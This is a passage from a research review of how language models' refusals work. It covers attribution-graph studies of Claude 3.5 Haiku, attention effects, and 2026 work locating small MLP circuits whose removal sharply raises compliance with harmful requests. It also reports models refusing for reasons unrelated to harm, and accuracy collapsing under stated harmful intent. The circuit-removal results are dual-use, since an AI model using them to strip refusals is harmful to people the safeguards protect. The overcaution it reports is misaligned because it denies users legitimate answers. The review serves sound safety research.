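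The model seems to have started a refusal and then filled in something plausible to refuse. The reason given in a refusal can therefore be wrong about what the user requested as well as about what caused the refusal. This weakens evidence based on how refusals describe the request, including Zhang and colleagues' evidence that models treat an added word as part of the request.

#### Different grounds in one model

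These cases suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses for different reasons. The danger of a mixture mattered for the advertisement, the combination of verb and object for the direct question, and spelling for the question about detection. The model can also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport an invented person plays, features for being unable to answer led it to apologize, starting with "I". Those features seem to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them.

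A method that averages over many refusals would mix those that rest on trigger words with those that rest on a representation of harm. The resulting refusal direction could then appear to represent both, even if no single refusal rests on both.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. The examples show that a refusal can take a certain route, but not how often this happens. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and understanding one graph can take more than an hour.

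#### How the model directs its attention

Because the method holds attention fixed, an edge can show that information moved from "bomb" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. In the steering experiment, activating the feature for making a bomb led to refusal only when the researchers let attention change, so part of the effect passed through a mechanism missing from the graph.

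The missing part may matter for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that MLP outputs pointed toward refusal about equally on both kinds of prompt, while several attention components did so only on harmful ones. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs contribute most of the refusal signal, if attention supplies much of the information that varies between requests.

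*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also gives evidence for the role of attention. At the token where the model decides how to begin its reply, activations in four models varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. At positions within the content of the prompt, they varied along more than 33 in the three models for which the paper reports a comparison. Attention heads therefore have to select which information about the request reaches the decision.

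In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined this kind of selection by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct choice in about 93% of cases, so the information needed to answer correctly was usually present in the model.

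Harm-detection features and a refusal feature together reduced attention to the correct answer. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably do so, perhaps because the model represents harm across many features and layers.

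This experiment keeps the question fixed and changes only the user's stated purpose, so it shows that harm information can affect a response through attention. But the harm-detection features respond to harmful phrases, and the statements of intent presumably contained alarming words. Comparing them with harmless statements that contain the same words, such as a plan to prevent an attack, would show whether purpose or vocabulary caused the drop.

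#### Inactive features and unexplained error

An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it is better at explaining why a model refused than why it did not. If a model answers the question about the roommate's tea, the important fact may be that a feature for drugging someone stayed inactive, which the graph would not show. Researchers can look for such features by comparing the graph with one for an openly harmful version of the question, but they need to have a suitable pair of prompts in mind.

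Error nodes are a different problem because they could carry information about harm, words or anything else. Ameisen and colleagues describe another case in which the model refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious code. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal began. The transcoder has fewer suitable features for unusual text, so its graphs are least informative for disguised requests, which would best show whether a refusal depends on words or on harm.

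A replacement can also match the model's output while working differently inside. Lindsey and colleagues saw a sign of this when they activated features for unfamiliar names. Their graph suggested this would make the model decline to answer, but it did not. They report that such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

### Circuits found in 2026

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behavior. Instead of tracing one prompt, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched three base models for a small circuit that could produce refusals across many harmful prompts. They kept the models' weights fixed and learned which MLP neurons to switch off, by minimizing

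$$\alpha L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{circuit}) + \beta L_{\text{comply}}(\text{rest}) + \lambda\,(\text{circuit size}).$$

The first term rewards the circuit for refusing harmful requests when the other MLP neurons are off. The second rewards the model for answering those requests when the circuit is off, and the third keeps the circuit small. The researchers then tested the results on harmful prompts from a different collection:

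| Base model | Refusal, whole model (%) | Refusal, circuit only (%) | Refusal, circuit removed (%) | Size of circuit (% of neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.04 | 100 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.15 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.63 | 100 | 0 | 0.75 |

Removing the circuits also raised the share of HarmBench requests that the models answered from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing random neurons had much less effect, so these circuits do influence refusal. But the search used no harmless prompts. A circuit that made the model refuse every request would satisfy the first term perfectly, so a 100% refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't show that the circuit detects harm, or even alarming words.

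When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from independent starting points, the resulting circuits overlapped by 26% on average, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit. If two circuits are the same size, that overlap means each has about 41% of its neurons in common with the other. This is far more than chance would produce in circuits this small, but most of the neurons in each circuit still differ. A circuit that is sufficient to produce refusal may therefore be one of several, and an account of one circuit can miss others that use different information.

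It is also unclear how much of a chat model's refusal mechanism comes from its base model. In OLMo, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a cosine of 0.155 between the refusal directions before and after post-training. This was about twice the value for a matched random comparison, but low enough that the paper calls the later mechanism largely new. Yu and colleagues found that refusal circuits changed gradually as they trained Llama, with the overlap between neighboring checkpoints falling from 98% to 78%. However, they started each search from the previous circuit, which makes finding a similar one more likely. Both results are compatible with a base model that can already refuse in some way and a chat model that mostly learns a different way.

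*Decided Upstream, Written Late* measured how closely refusal followed harm information in a multilingual model. Refused and answered prompts differed most along the harm direction at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen refused prompt would have a higher harm value than a randomly chosen answered one only about 75% of the time. The harm value therefore predicted refusal only moderately well, so refusal may also have depended on words, other information about the request, or harm information that the direction missed.
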